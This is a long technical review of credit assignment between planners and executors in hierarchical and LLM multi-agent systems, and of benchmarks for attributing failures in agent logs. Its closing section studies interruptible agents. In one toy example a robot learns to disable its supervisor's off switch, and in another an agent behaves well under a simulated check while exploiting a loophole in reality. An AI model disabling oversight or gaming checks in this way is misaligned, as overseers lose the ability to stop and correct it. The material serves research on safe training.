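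Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization*, derive the general rule for a language-model planner that delegates to workers. The probability of a whole run is a product of the probabilities of the planner's choices, the workers' choices and the responses of tools such as a search engine. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the tools' terms drop out because training doesn't change the tools. This leaves

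gradient of expected reward = average over runs of R × (planner's terms + workers' terms),

where R is the run's reward and each term is the adjustment that would make one of the choices more likely. The same R multiplies both sets of terms, so the calculation involves no judgement about which part deserved it.

Many recent systems replace R with a comparison. Under group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times, and each run gets a score, its advantage:

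A = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of eight runs succeed, every choice in those two gets an advantage of 1.73 and every choice in the other six gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the start of training a small model, this happened in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

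In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) argues informally that the longer a run is, the less usable information a shared reward carries about each decision in it. The AI company Moonshot has reported runs of up to 1,500 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.5 agents.

### Two parts learning at once

Training either component also changes what the other has to learn. In the notation a = C(s, p), training the corrector changes C, so the same proposal p in the same state s can lead to a different executed action a. The proposer's experience of which proposals worked is then out of date. The corrector has a similar problem, because the proposals it trains on change as the proposer learns.

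One solution is to train only one part. In *MATCH*, Ye, Wei and colleagues (2026) train robots to follow written directions through buildings. They point out that if the executor is fixed, the planner may learn to avoid a difficult doorway, but the executor never learns to get through it. Training both from scratch doesn't work either, since an untrained executor never reaches the planner's targets and an untrained planner sends the executor to arbitrary places. Ye and colleagues therefore train each part separately, then the planner with a frozen executor, and finally both together.

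### Feudal learning

Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning worked on these problems long before language-model agents existed. In their systems, a higher level sets subgoals and a lower level chooses the actions to reach them. The higher level is a proposer. The lower level is in the corrector's position because its choice is what gets executed, but it often misses a subgoal because it lacks the skill to reach it, not because it has rejected the subgoal as bad.

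In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton gave each level its own reward. Their program searches a maze for a goal. Managers at the top are responsible for large regions, and managers below them for quarters of those regions. A manager can order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search the current region.

Under a rule that Dayan and Hinton call reward hiding, a manager gives its sub-manager full reward for carrying out an order, even a mistaken one. A sub-manager that doesn't carry out the order gets nothing, even if it happens to satisfy the manager's own goal. The lower levels can therefore become competent before the top level has ever succeeded.

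In Dayan and Hinton's scheme, managers also update their estimates only when the levels below did as ordered. Otherwise a manager might credit the order "go north" for a reward the agent earned by going east.

In a 32 by 32 maze, the feudal system learned more slowly than ordinary reinforcement learning at first, then much faster. The same happened when Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, though they warn that they did little to tune the settings. The method wastes many early actions, and each sub-manager has to learn to carry out every possible order, including useless ones.

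Reward hiding makes the lower level responsible only for obeying orders and the higher level responsible for choosing them. This suits an executor whose only job is to reach subgoals. It would be a bad way to train a safety filter, because a filter is supposed to depart from bad proposals, and this reward would train it to follow them.

### Relabelling old subgoals

Collecting experience with a robot is slow, so many learning algorithms store past runs and reuse them. These runs are misleading if the lower level has changed since they were recorded. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) addressed this with HIRO, a system that edits the old records.

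In HIRO, the higher level chooses a goal g every c steps. The goal is a desired change in the robot's state, such as "8 metres forward". After each step, the system subtracts the movement already made, so that the goal always describes what remains, and the lower level's reward is minus the remaining distance. Before reusing an old record, the algorithm asks which goal would make the current lower-level policy μ most likely to produce the recorded actions. It replaces g with the goal g̃ that maximises

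−½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²,

where the sum runs over the c steps, sᵢ and aᵢ are the recorded state and action at step i, and g̃ᵢ is what remains of g̃ at that point. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, this is the logarithm of the actions' probability. Nachum and colleagues don't search every possible goal. They compare ten candidates: the original goal, the change that actually occurred, and eight random goals centred on that change.

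Hierarchical Actor-Critic, which Levy and colleagues introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017), replaces the requested subgoal with the state that the lower level reached. *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) explains that this simulates a lower level that behaves optimally. The higher level's training target therefore doesn't change as the lower level learns.

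With these records alone, the higher level would never learn that some subgoals are out of reach. The algorithm therefore tests a fraction of the subgoals by having the lower level act without its usual exploratory randomness. If the lower level fails to reach the subgoal, the algorithm stores an extra record with the original subgoal, a penalty, and a discount factor γ of 0, so that no later reward can offset the penalty.

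For example, suppose a planner orders a robot in a corridor to move 8 metres forward in two steps. At this point in training, the executor covers a quarter of the remaining distance at each step, so the robot moves 2 metres, then 1.5, for a total of 3.5 metres. After more training, the executor covers half of the remaining distance at each step. The same order would now move the robot 6 metres, so the record of the first attempt understates what the order achieves.

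To relabel the record, HIRO checks what the improved executor would do at the two recorded positions, 0 and 2 metres, and compares this with the recorded moves of 2 and 1.5 metres. These are three of the ten candidates, assuming that 4.5 is among the random ones:

| Candidate order | Move from 0 m | Move from 2 m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m (the original) | 4 m | 3 m | −3.125 |
| 3.5 m (the distance covered) | 1.75 m | 0.75 m | −0.3125 |
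| 4.5 m (a random candidate) | 2.25 m | 1.25 m | −0.0625 |

HIRO would choose 4.5 metres. If the planner gave that order now, the robot would end up at about 3.4 metres, close to the recorded 3.5.

Hierarchical Actor-Critic would change the recorded order to 3.5 metres. The improved executor would travel only 2.6 metres if given that order, so the new record is accurate only for the perfect executor that the method assumes. If the run was a test, the algorithm would also store the order of 8 metres with a penalty. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018) sets out both record formats. The penalty is still fair here because the improved executor would also miss 8 metres, but in other cases a penalty can remain stored after the executor has learned to carry out the order.

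*Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compares HIRO's relabelling, Hierarchical Actor-Critic's relabelling and no relabelling on a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. Both kinds of relabelling led to faster learning than none, and HIRO's did better than Hierarchical Actor-Critic's. The comparison used only one maze and about five runs per method, so it doesn't settle which is better in general.

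Relabelling helps learning but destroys evidence about responsibility. In the corridor, the planner asked for more than the executor could deliver, and the executor fell 4.5 metres short. HIRO's record shows an order of 4.5 metres and a shortfall of 1 metre, while Hierarchical Actor-Critic's shows an order of 3.5 metres and no shortfall. An investigator with only the relabelled record couldn't tell which part departed from the plan, or that either did. Engineers who may have to explain a failure should therefore keep the original order and note which version of the executor received it.

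### Comparing with a default

Relabelling corrects the planner's records but leaves both levels' rewards as they were. A difference reward instead estimates what one part added. The researchers David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the idea around 2000 for large teams of learning agents. If G is the score of the whole system, a part receives

D = G(actual) − G(with this part's action replaced by a default).

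Suppose a warehouse robot proposes to drive down an aisle at full speed and its safety filter slows it down. A fast delivery is worth 10, a slow one 8, stopping 0 and hitting a person −100. The filter's difference reward depends on the default:

| Default | Person in the aisle | Empty aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the proposal | 8 − (−100) = 108 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| Stop the robot | 8 − 0 = 8 | 8 − 0 = 8 |

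If the default is to pass the proposal, the filter gets a lot of credit for the rescue and loses a little for the needless override. If the default is to stop, it gets equal credit for both. The same ambiguity in "without this" made the fatal swerve hard to judge.

The choice of default matters less for training. The second term in D doesn't depend on the filter's action, so changing that action changes D and G by the same amount. The same action is therefore best for both, whichever default the designer picks. A well-chosen default does speed up learning, because it cancels much of the variation from the other parts.

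Another option is to use the part's own average behaviour as the default, as in COMA, a method Zhang describes. With a person in the aisle, a filter that slows the robot half the time and otherwise passes the proposal scores −46 on average, so its reward for slowing the robot is 54. As the filter learns to slow the robot every time, the average rises to 8 and the reward falls to 0. That is fine for training, since the filter has nothing left to learn here. But someone who read these rewards as contributions would wrongly conclude that a perfectly reliable filter contributes nothing.

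Difference rewards also require a score for a run that never happened. A simulator can provide this, but getting it for a language-model agent doing research on the web takes a lot of computation. *DAGent* (2026) notes that removing one agent's work would mean re-running every later step that used it. Its method bases credit partly on whether the record shows that a step fed into the final answer. This takes much less computation, but an answer can use a step's output without benefiting from it. The method also works only if the system never deletes or rearranges steps after running them, because otherwise the record would not show what information was available to each step.

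Fan and colleagues had a separate model rate whether each step of a run made progress, and initially compared each step's rating with the average for the task. On WebShop, an untrained agent mostly buys the wrong products, so purchases got low ratings and searches got high ones. Training on this comparison would have made the agent browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues noticed the problem in the ratings before any training and compared purchases only with other purchases. Adding these ratings to GRPO raised the success rate from 59% to 72%. The rating model's input included whether the run had succeeded, so its ratings are not independent evidence of which steps were good.

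### Planners and executors built from language models

Zhang's survey describes three ways to train an orchestrator and its sub-agents:

- Train only the orchestrator and leave the sub-agents fixed.
- Train them together, with a shared baseline but a separate advantage for each agent.
- Train each agent on its own signal, with a central critic (a learned estimate of expected reward).

Training only the orchestrator is the cheapest and most common approach, and Moonshot used it for Kimi K2.5. The sub-agents stay fixed while the orchestrator learns, which gives it stable behavior to train against but does not improve their skills. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) points out that if one model plays both roles, the orchestrator trains with the old version of the model as its sub-agent but has to work with the new version after deployment.

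Zhang places MATPO and M-GRPO in the third category, but neither uses a critic, and only M-GRPO gives the worker its own signal. In MATPO, Mo and colleagues use one model as both planner and worker. They calculate the planner's advantage from the final answer and copy it unchanged to every worker that the planner called. A worker that found the right page therefore gets a negative score if the planner misread its report.

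Even with this crude sharing, MATPO correctly answered 42.6% of the questions in GAIA-text, which require web research, compared with 32.2% for a single agent trained with GRPO. Because the comparison was with a single agent, it doesn't show whether giving the workers separate credit would have done better. Mo and colleagues also found that the system did substantially better if the worker could see the user's original question. The executor in the double error lacked this information, and Dayan and Hinton deliberately hid it from their lower levels.

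M-GRPO, by Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, uses separate models for the main agent and the sub-agent. It compares the main agent's runs with each other and the sub-agent's runs with each other. The main agent's reward depends almost entirely on the final answer. If the sub-agent's output has a valid format, its reward is

0.1 × format + 0.4 × correctness of the final answer + 0.5 × quality of the subtask,

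where another language model judges the quality. Suppose all three scores run from 0 to 1. An excellent report in a failed run then earns 0.6, while a worthless one in a successful run earns 0.5. Hong and colleagues argue that more weight on the final answer would punish good sub-agents for the main agent's mistakes, and that more weight on quality would encourage work that pleases the judge without helping the team. They call the balance crucial, but their experiments don't vary it. Training both agents did better than training only the main agent on all three of their benchmarks.

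*From Delegation to Coordination* uses a model to judge the sub-agents' reports without showing it the main agent's answer or whether that answer was correct, since this information could bias its judgment. A useful report can then earn credit even if the team fails.

*HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the moving target by alternating between two training phases. In the planning phase, a language model writes several plans for the same task and carries out each one, always choosing its most likely action. Because execution involves no random choices, differences in the results should mostly reflect the plans, and the algorithm reinforces only the words of the plans. In the execution phase, the model carries out the best of these plans several times, with some randomness in its choice of actions. The plan is the same each time, so the algorithm reinforces only the actions.

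Jin and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the method, using a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Version | Success on ALFWorld | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Random plan in the execution phase, instead of the best | 89.7% | 81.5% |
| Both levels updated at the same time | 85.3% | 74.8% |
| No separate levels | 77.6% | 66.1% |

Updating both levels at once lowered performance by 7 points on ALFWorld and 9 on WebShop, so each level seems to have trouble learning while the other is changing. Removing the levels lowered performance further, but that version also lacked the alternating phases, so the drop isn't due only to losing the hierarchy.

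The planning phase resembles a swap test, in which an engineer replaces one part and holds the other fixed. The resulting credit holds only for the current executor, so a low score doesn't show that a plan was bad. An excellent plan that the executor can't yet carry out scores lower than a mediocre one that it can. Jin and colleagues see this as useful for training, because the planner starts with simple plans and moves on to harder ones as execution improves.

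The executor in HiMAC isn't completely frozen, because it shares one set of weights with the planner, so an update to the planning also changes the execution. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (Qiao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using two models. It first trains the executor with the planner frozen, then the planner with the executor frozen. The drawback is that the executor has practised only on plans the planner made before its own training.

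Designers sometimes give a part more of the blame than it caused. In MATCH, the planner's reward for each order is

(progress along the route − distance by which the robot missed its target) / length of the route,

with a further reward at the end of the run. The planner pays for a miss even if the cause was randomness in the executor's own behaviour. Ye and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the planner is responsible for how its choice turns out and can see the executor's estimates of how reachable each target is. So where Dayan and Hinton's managers learned nothing from orders that the lower levels failed to carry out, this planner has a duty to anticipate such failures. The progress term stops it from meeting that duty by choosing only easy targets.

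### Paying both parts in full

Economists have studied a similar problem in firms. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström considered partners who produce something jointly and can't observe one another's effort. He showed that, under fairly general conditions, no rule that divides exactly what they earn among them can give every partner an incentive to put in the efficient amount of effort.

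Suppose each unit of effort by either of two partners brings in £1, and e units of effort cost a partner the equivalent of £e²/2. The efficient effort is one unit each, which brings in £2 at a cost of £1, leaving a surplus of £1. If the partners split the revenue equally, each gets only 50p per unit of effort and stops at half a unit, so the surplus falls to 75p. Paying each partner the full £1 per unit would restore the incentive, but the partnership would owe twice what it earned. Holmström's solution is to bring in an outsider who can absorb the difference. For example, the partners could agree that the outsider keeps everything if revenue falls below the efficient level.

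Rewards in training are numbers in a program, so the components' rewards don't have to add up to a fixed total. An algorithm can give the full reward to both the planner and the executor, much as MATPO does. When either component improves, its reward then rises by exactly as much as the system's. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic's impossibility result is also less of a concern here, because it applies only to rules whose shares add up to the total loss.

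Giving each component full credit for the result doesn't guarantee that they will find the best combination. Suppose a planner and an executor both use an old map and succeed half the time. They would always succeed if both used a new map, but always fail if they used different maps. Neither gains by switching alone, so training may leave both using the old one.

An engineer also can't determine from the rewards which component deserved the credit. After a successful run, the planner and the executor each receive 1, whether the executor carried out a good plan or corrected a bad one.

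## Finding the part at fault after an LLM agent fails

When an agent built from language models fails at a task, its developer usually has a log of what each component did and wants to know which component to fix. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. An attribution method has to identify, from the log, the one component whose mistake caused the failure and the step where it made that mistake. Most methods do this by asking another language model to read the log.

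*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. Human experts labelled each of its 184 failed runs, which come from 127 systems. Captain-Agent, a program that assembles a new team of agents for each task, produced 126 of the runs, which average about 9 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and average about 52 steps.

In Who&When, an error is decisive if correcting it and letting the run continue would have turned failure into success. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the root cause. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same definition.

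This is the but-for test applied to one step at a time, and it fails in the same case. The double error, with its wrong year and wrong line, has no decisive step, so a method that must name one cannot be right. In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) define the target as the smallest set of steps whose correction would recover the right answer, which here contains both mistakes. In practice they focus on single steps, to match the benchmark's labels. *ASCon* (2026) allows several faulty components, each with its own faulty steps. *ReCast* (2026) keeps the single label but warns that the other steps may also contain errors, so developers shouldn't treat them as examples of good behaviour.

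The best methods in the original study found the right component in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the component, while going through it one step at a time was better for finding the step. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that random guessing finds the right component 29% of the time and the right step 19% of the time on the short logs, and 12% and 4% on the long ones.

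### What the log has to contain

The Who&When logs record what each component wrote but not the input it received. If an executor searched for the wrong year, a reader can't tell whether it misread its instructions or followed them. Chen and colleagues estimate that this missing information prevents developers from reliably attributing at least 21% of the failures in Who&When.

Their own benchmark, TraceElephant (April 2026), also records the inputs. They placed a logging program between each system and its language model to store every request and reply, and they preserved the systems so that others can rerun them. Of 380 runs, 220 failed: 85 from Captain-Agent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent. Their main attribution method is an agent that can look up the input and output of any step.

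| What the method could use | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full log and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The metadata describe the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design. In every row, the method also received the correct answer or the software test results. Without this help, the scores for the full log fall to 59.1% and 26.1%.

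The scores for components are less impressive than they look, because a method that always named the agents that browse or edit code would be right about half the time. The scores for steps also combine very different results for early and late errors. In Magentic-One's logs, the method found the decisive step in 52% of cases when that step came in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it came in the first third. Bad plans tend to come early and show their effects later, so a developer who tallies these automatic verdicts will probably undercount the planner's mistakes.

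The labels are uncertain too. Three experienced developers labelled the logs independently, then discussed the doubtful cases until they all agreed. Before the discussion, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Some of these logs probably have more than one defensible answer, so a perfect score would mean little. But the developers agreed well enough that ambiguity can't explain most of the method's errors.

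### Two rules applied to one log

Chen and colleagues look for the step at which failure became inevitable, rather than the earliest error. They count a run as recoverable while a component meant to catch the error has yet to act, so if a later verifier should have caught an error and didn't, the verifier is at fault.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest ticket for a direct train from Leeds to London that arrives by 10 a.m. The executor can see this request and is instructed to check every plan against it before starting.

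| Step | Component | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Writes a plan to buy the cheapest direct ticket that leaves by 10 a.m. |
| 2 | Executor | Checks the plan against the request and approves it |
| 3 | Executor | Finds a £95 train that arrives at 9:20 and a £40 train that leaves at 9:45 |
| 4 | Executor | Buys the £40 ticket, which is non-refundable |

Under the earliest-error rule, the planner is at fault at step 1, because a correct plan would have led to the right ticket. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the executor is at fault at step 2, because it had a duty to catch the mistake and missed it. If we delete the instruction to check, along with step 2, the planner is at fault under their rule too. Which component is at fault under their rule therefore depends on a single sentence in the executor's prompt, even though the same bad plan leads to the same purchase.

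Their formal definition, taken literally, gives a third answer because it selects the first step after which every feasible continuation fails. The executor could still have noticed the arrival time after step 2, so it was the purchase at step 4 that made failure inevitable. Without a list of duties, this definition would place many faults at the last irreversible action. The list moves the fault back to the missed check, much as the last clear chance rule depends on what the later party should have noticed.

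The earliest-error rule helps stop errors at their source, and developers can apply it without knowing each component's duties. But under this rule, a checker that approves everything would never be at fault, because some other component always made the first mistake. Chen and colleagues' rule would assign fault to that checker, so it is better for auditing safeguards. It is a poor way to compare two planners, though, because it would assign no fault to a planner whose bad plans always went to a checker first. A developer can avoid both problems by recording where the error entered and which component then failed to catch it. For the train ticket, the developer would record the planner at step 1 and the executor at step 2.

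### A test for loops

Agents often fail by repeating a loop in which the planner gives an instruction, the executor fails, and the planner tries again. Wang and colleagues' method, CHIEF, includes a test for deciding which component is at fault.

CHIEF uses a language model to divide the log into subtasks, define success for each, and draw a graph of how information and errors could pass between them. Working backwards from the failure, it lists the steps that fall short, rules out errors that a later step corrected, and tries to separate the origin of the failure from its consequences. When it finds a loop, it assigns the fault to the planner if the planner kept responding to errors with essentially the same thought or command, and to the executor if the planner made sensible changes of strategy but the executor still produced bad results.

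One of Wang and colleagues' two examples fits the test well. A planner needs information about version 2 of something. The browsing agent finds that version 1 is obsolete and supplies a link to version 2, but the planner keeps sending it back to version 1.

Their other example is a problem for the test. A planner asks for a shop in a certain area with 24-hour opening and self-service printing. The executor, a browsing agent, ignores "self-service" and returns an unsuitable shop. The planner notices and restates its conditions, and the executor makes a similar mistake. Wang and colleagues reasonably blame the executor, describing the planner's reply as a change of strategy. But the planner only repeated its request, so the test as worded would blame the planner. Their verdict seems to depend on judging that the request was right all along, and the pattern of repetition can't show that.

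The test can also identify the wrong component. Suppose a user wants a report that is available only behind a login. The planner tries a search engine, then the site's own search, then a web archive. The executor carries out each order properly and finds no way in. Because the planner kept changing strategy and the executor kept failing, the test attributes the failure to the executor. But no executor could have succeeded, and the planner should have asked the user for access. The test can also wrongly attribute a failure to the planner. If a page loads only one time in three, repeating the order is sensible, but the test would treat the repetition as the planner's fault.

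A swap test would handle both cases better. A developer could give the same orders to an executor known to be competent. If it also fails, the original executor probably wasn't the problem.

### Training on repaired and sabotaged runs

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to read logs instead of prompting a large one. Training it required far more labelled failures than people had produced, so the researchers generated the labels automatically, using six existing multi-agent systems.

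Zhang and colleagues collected over 2,000 labelled failures in two ways. For a run that failed, an analyser model with access to the correct answer went through the log from the beginning. At each step it proposed a small correction, and the system ran again from that point. The first correction that led to success marked the decisive step. For a run that succeeded, a program corrupted the action at a randomly chosen step. If the run then failed, that step was labelled as decisive. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, using GRPO with rewards for naming the right component and the right step.

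The trained model found the right component in about 64% of the Who&When failures and the right step in about 32%, outperforming much larger general models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhang and colleagues also gave its diagnoses to existing systems, including the software-writing system MetaGPT, and report performance gains of 4.8% to 14.2%. These gains matter more than agreement with human labels, because a diagnosis is meant to help someone fix the system.

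The labels from failed runs have a weakness, however. The published procedure tries one re-run per step and stops at the first success, but language-model agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt by luck. Suppose each re-run has a 10% chance of success even if the correction is irrelevant. After ten irrelevant corrections, the chance that at least one has appeared to work is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

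The procedure would then label an early step that was not at fault, which in many systems belongs to the planner. It also produces no label when no single correction would make the run succeed, so the training data excludes failures like the double error.

### The best scores so far

Among these methods, the highest overall score on Who&When for identifying the step at fault is 50.0%, with 72.3% for identifying the component. A different team, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, achieved this in August 2026 with a filter called DuoTrace, described in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*. They trained the filter on successful runs so that it could flag the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed run. CORRECT, an existing attribution method, then reads only those steps and their immediate neighbours.

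| Method | Scores from | Short logs: component | Short logs: step | Long logs: component | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | Rafi and colleagues, quoting its developers | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF | Wang and colleagues | 76.8% | 52.0% | 77.6% | 29.3% |
| CHIEF, run again | Rafi and colleagues | 52.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 10.3% |
| FALAT | Rafi and colleagues | 68.0% | 46.0% | 73.0% | 29.1% |
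| CORRECT with DuoTrace | Zhang and colleagues | 72.2% | 58.7% | 72.4% | 31.0% |

Both rows for CHIEF show results with the language model DeepSeek V3.2, but the scores in the second are far lower. Different settings may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues' scores in the table are for a version that could see the correct answer, but they still report 72.4% and 29.3% on the long logs without that answer. Rafi and colleagues' re-run warrants some caution because they were testing a rival method. Still, with a gap this large, small differences between scores from different papers mean very little.

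Comparisons under a common set-up are more informative. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (November 2026) reran ten earlier methods alongside their own. CoLFA starts from the final answer and traces hand-offs and repeated content backwards, so the model reads in detail only the steps that seem to have fed into the result. They tested the methods on Who&When and LongRCA, a newer collection of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. CoLFA had the highest step accuracy in all four main comparisons. It beat the best earlier method by only 1.84 to 3.26 points but used 66% to 90% fewer tokens.

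Knowing roughly where a fault occurred can still save a developer time. With one of the language models tested, Rafi and colleagues' method found the exact step in 25.9% of the long logs and came within five steps of it in 53.4%. Five steps on either side make a range of eleven, about a fifth of an average long log. That range can easily include both a planner's instruction and the executor's response, so it may not show which of them was at fault.

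On the long logs, an older method called FAMAS still has a higher step score (41.4%) than any method in the table. It runs the failed task many times and looks for actions that are more common in failures than in successes. According to Wang and colleagues, this uses about eight times as many tokens as CHIEF.

### Replay, and who finishes the run

Replay, in which a developer changes the suspected step and sees what happens, may help settle disagreements about labels, depending on how it is done. Chen and colleagues pick up to three suspected steps, change the input at each to steer the component away from the error, and watch the next three steps. They don't continue to the end because many of the systems would fail later for other reasons. Their replay therefore tests whether the component's behaviour improves locally, which is weaker than testing whether the error was decisive.

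Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, published in October, ran many replays to the end. They use "executor" for whichever agent finishes the run after a correction, so their experiments concern single agents and not planner-executor pairs. Let h be the history up to some step, a the original action and a′ a replacement. The value of the repair for executor e is

R = p(success | h, a′, e) − p(success | h, a, e).

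If the original action succeeds in 20% of re-runs and the replacement succeeds in 70%, the repair's value is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Subtracting the original action's success rate avoids crediting the repair for successes that would have happened without it.

Developers often test repairs with a stronger model than the one that will use them. To measure how this affects the choice of repair, Liao and Liang took 60 failed runs of a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks. They fixed a set of possible repairs at three points in each run, chose among them in different ways, and measured how much each choice helped the original agent. When they chose repairs using five trial runs per candidate by the agent itself, its chance of success rose by 0.82. When a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family did the five trial runs instead, the gain was about 0.57. Even using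 twenty trial runs by the larger model worked only about as well as using one by the agent itself.

The stronger model's choices helped, but it often didn't need help where the small model did. In one run, the small model's best repair was to go to the fridge at the first step. The stronger model could already succeed from that point unaided, so the repair didn't help it there. It benefited most from the same action at step 20. The worst evaluator was the agent's own successor after one round of further training, whose choices left the original agent 0.55 to 0.60 worse off.

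The losses were smaller elsewhere. Letting the 14-billion-parameter model choose lowered the reward by 0.07 on the simulated shopping site WebShop. In a customer-service benchmark with two smaller models, the loss was 0.03, but choosing carefully added only 0.10 there.

Other models were bad at finding the step that the agent most needed to change. On a separate set of ALFWorld failures, the larger model's trial runs picked out the same step as the agent's own in only 32% of cases, about the rate expected from random guessing among three options. When the agent's own trial runs were split in half, the two halves agreed in 62% of cases. Once the step was set, however, other models chose actions that helped the agent almost as much as those it would have chosen for itself.

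The best place to repair a run therefore depends on both the log and the model that will finish it. A label based on replay should record the model and version that finished the run, and developers should recheck old labels after a model update. Liao and Liang repaired only runs by small open models in text environments, so larger agents may show a different pattern.

### Scoring planning and execution separately

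A developer can also look for the weaker part by replacing one part across many tasks, without diagnosing individual runs. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, did this with 104 tasks on live websites. They turned the subgoals that experts had marked as essential into plans of about three steps and gave these to an executor built on GPT-5-nano. The executor completed 38.5% of the plans and succeeded in 36.4% of the tasks.

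Almost two thirds of the tasks therefore failed even with a plan based on expert annotations, and Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck. About a third of the executor's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of the web addresses it went to directly didn't exist. GPT-5-nano is a small, cheap model from 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about the best current agents, but the method would work for them too.

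Aghzal and colleagues also scored the models' plans against the human ones. When the plans were in ordinary language, 61% of the human steps had a direct match in the model's plan and only 4% were missing. With PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, the figures were 68% and 2%. The researchers let the planner revise its plan once after a failure. Direct matches fell to 56% in ordinary language and 59% in PDDL, but the agents succeeded more often. With information about the failure, the planner could write plans that suited its executor better and resembled the human plans less. Similarity to a human plan is therefore an unreliable measure of a planner's contribution.

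Some of the executor's apparent failures may have come from sound plans whose steps were too large for it. When a model's plan split a human-written subgoal into smaller ones, the executor could often achieve a subgoal it had previously failed at. To separate this mismatch from the executor's own weakness, Aghzal and colleagues would also need to have a skilled person carry out the models' plans in the browser.

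## How a proposer learns under correction

A proposer that trains with a corrector receives rewards for the executed action a, which may differ from its proposal p. The proposer may learn to make proposals that the corrector accepts. It may also keep making bad proposals because the corrector fixes them, or steer the system into situations where corrections are rare. The outcome depends on the learning algorithm and on whether the training program records p or a. We assume for now that the corrector stays fixed, because one that also learns complicates this further.

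### Which algorithms take corrections into account

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied an early version of this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their setting, a supervisor interrupts a learning agent by temporarily replacing its policy with another. They showed that some common algorithms learn as if the interruptions never happened, while others adapt to them.

Langlois and Everitt extended this work to corrections of almost any kind with a model they call the modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability of each next situation, a reward and a discount factor γ. Their version adds one more element,

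P(a | π, s),

the probability that the system executes action a in situation s when the proposer's policy is π. Without a corrector, this is just the probability that π chooses a.

Many learning algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from executing a in s. After each step they move this estimate towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is some action in s′. The algorithms choose a′ in different ways. Without a corrector they still end up with equally good policies, but a corrector makes the choice important.

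Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching the end of a corridor. Half the time, a supervisor stops it in the corridor and it gets nothing. The robot can also take a detour to disable the supervisor's off switch. This lowers its reward by 2 but guarantees the delivery. Ignoring discounting, going straight earns an average reward of 5, and taking the detour earns 8.

| Algorithm | Choice of a′ | Estimated value of going straight | Learned behaviour |
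|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The action with the highest estimate | 10 | Leaves the switch alone |
| Virtual Sarsa | The action the policy would choose | 10 | Leaves the switch alone |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action the system executed | 5 | Disables the switch |
| Evolution strategies | None; compares the total rewards of whole policies | 5 | Disables the switch |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa overestimate the value of going straight because they calculate it as if the robot will be free to move once it is in the corridor. This error helps the supervisor because it removes any advantage in disabling the switch.

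Empirical Sarsa accounts for future corrections but not for the possibility that the current action will be corrected. Evolution strategies account for both. Langlois and Everitt built a small test that distinguishes them. An agent can perform a task in a simulation or in reality, and because of a flaw in the reward, exploiting a loophole earns more reward than completing the task. In the simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting the loophole earns 1. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. When the agent enters the real task, a supervisor checks whether its policy would exploit the loophole in the simulation. If so, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent receives a reward of −3. One time in ten, the environment sends the agent to the option it didn't choose, so that it gains experience of both.

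| Algorithm | Preferred option | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

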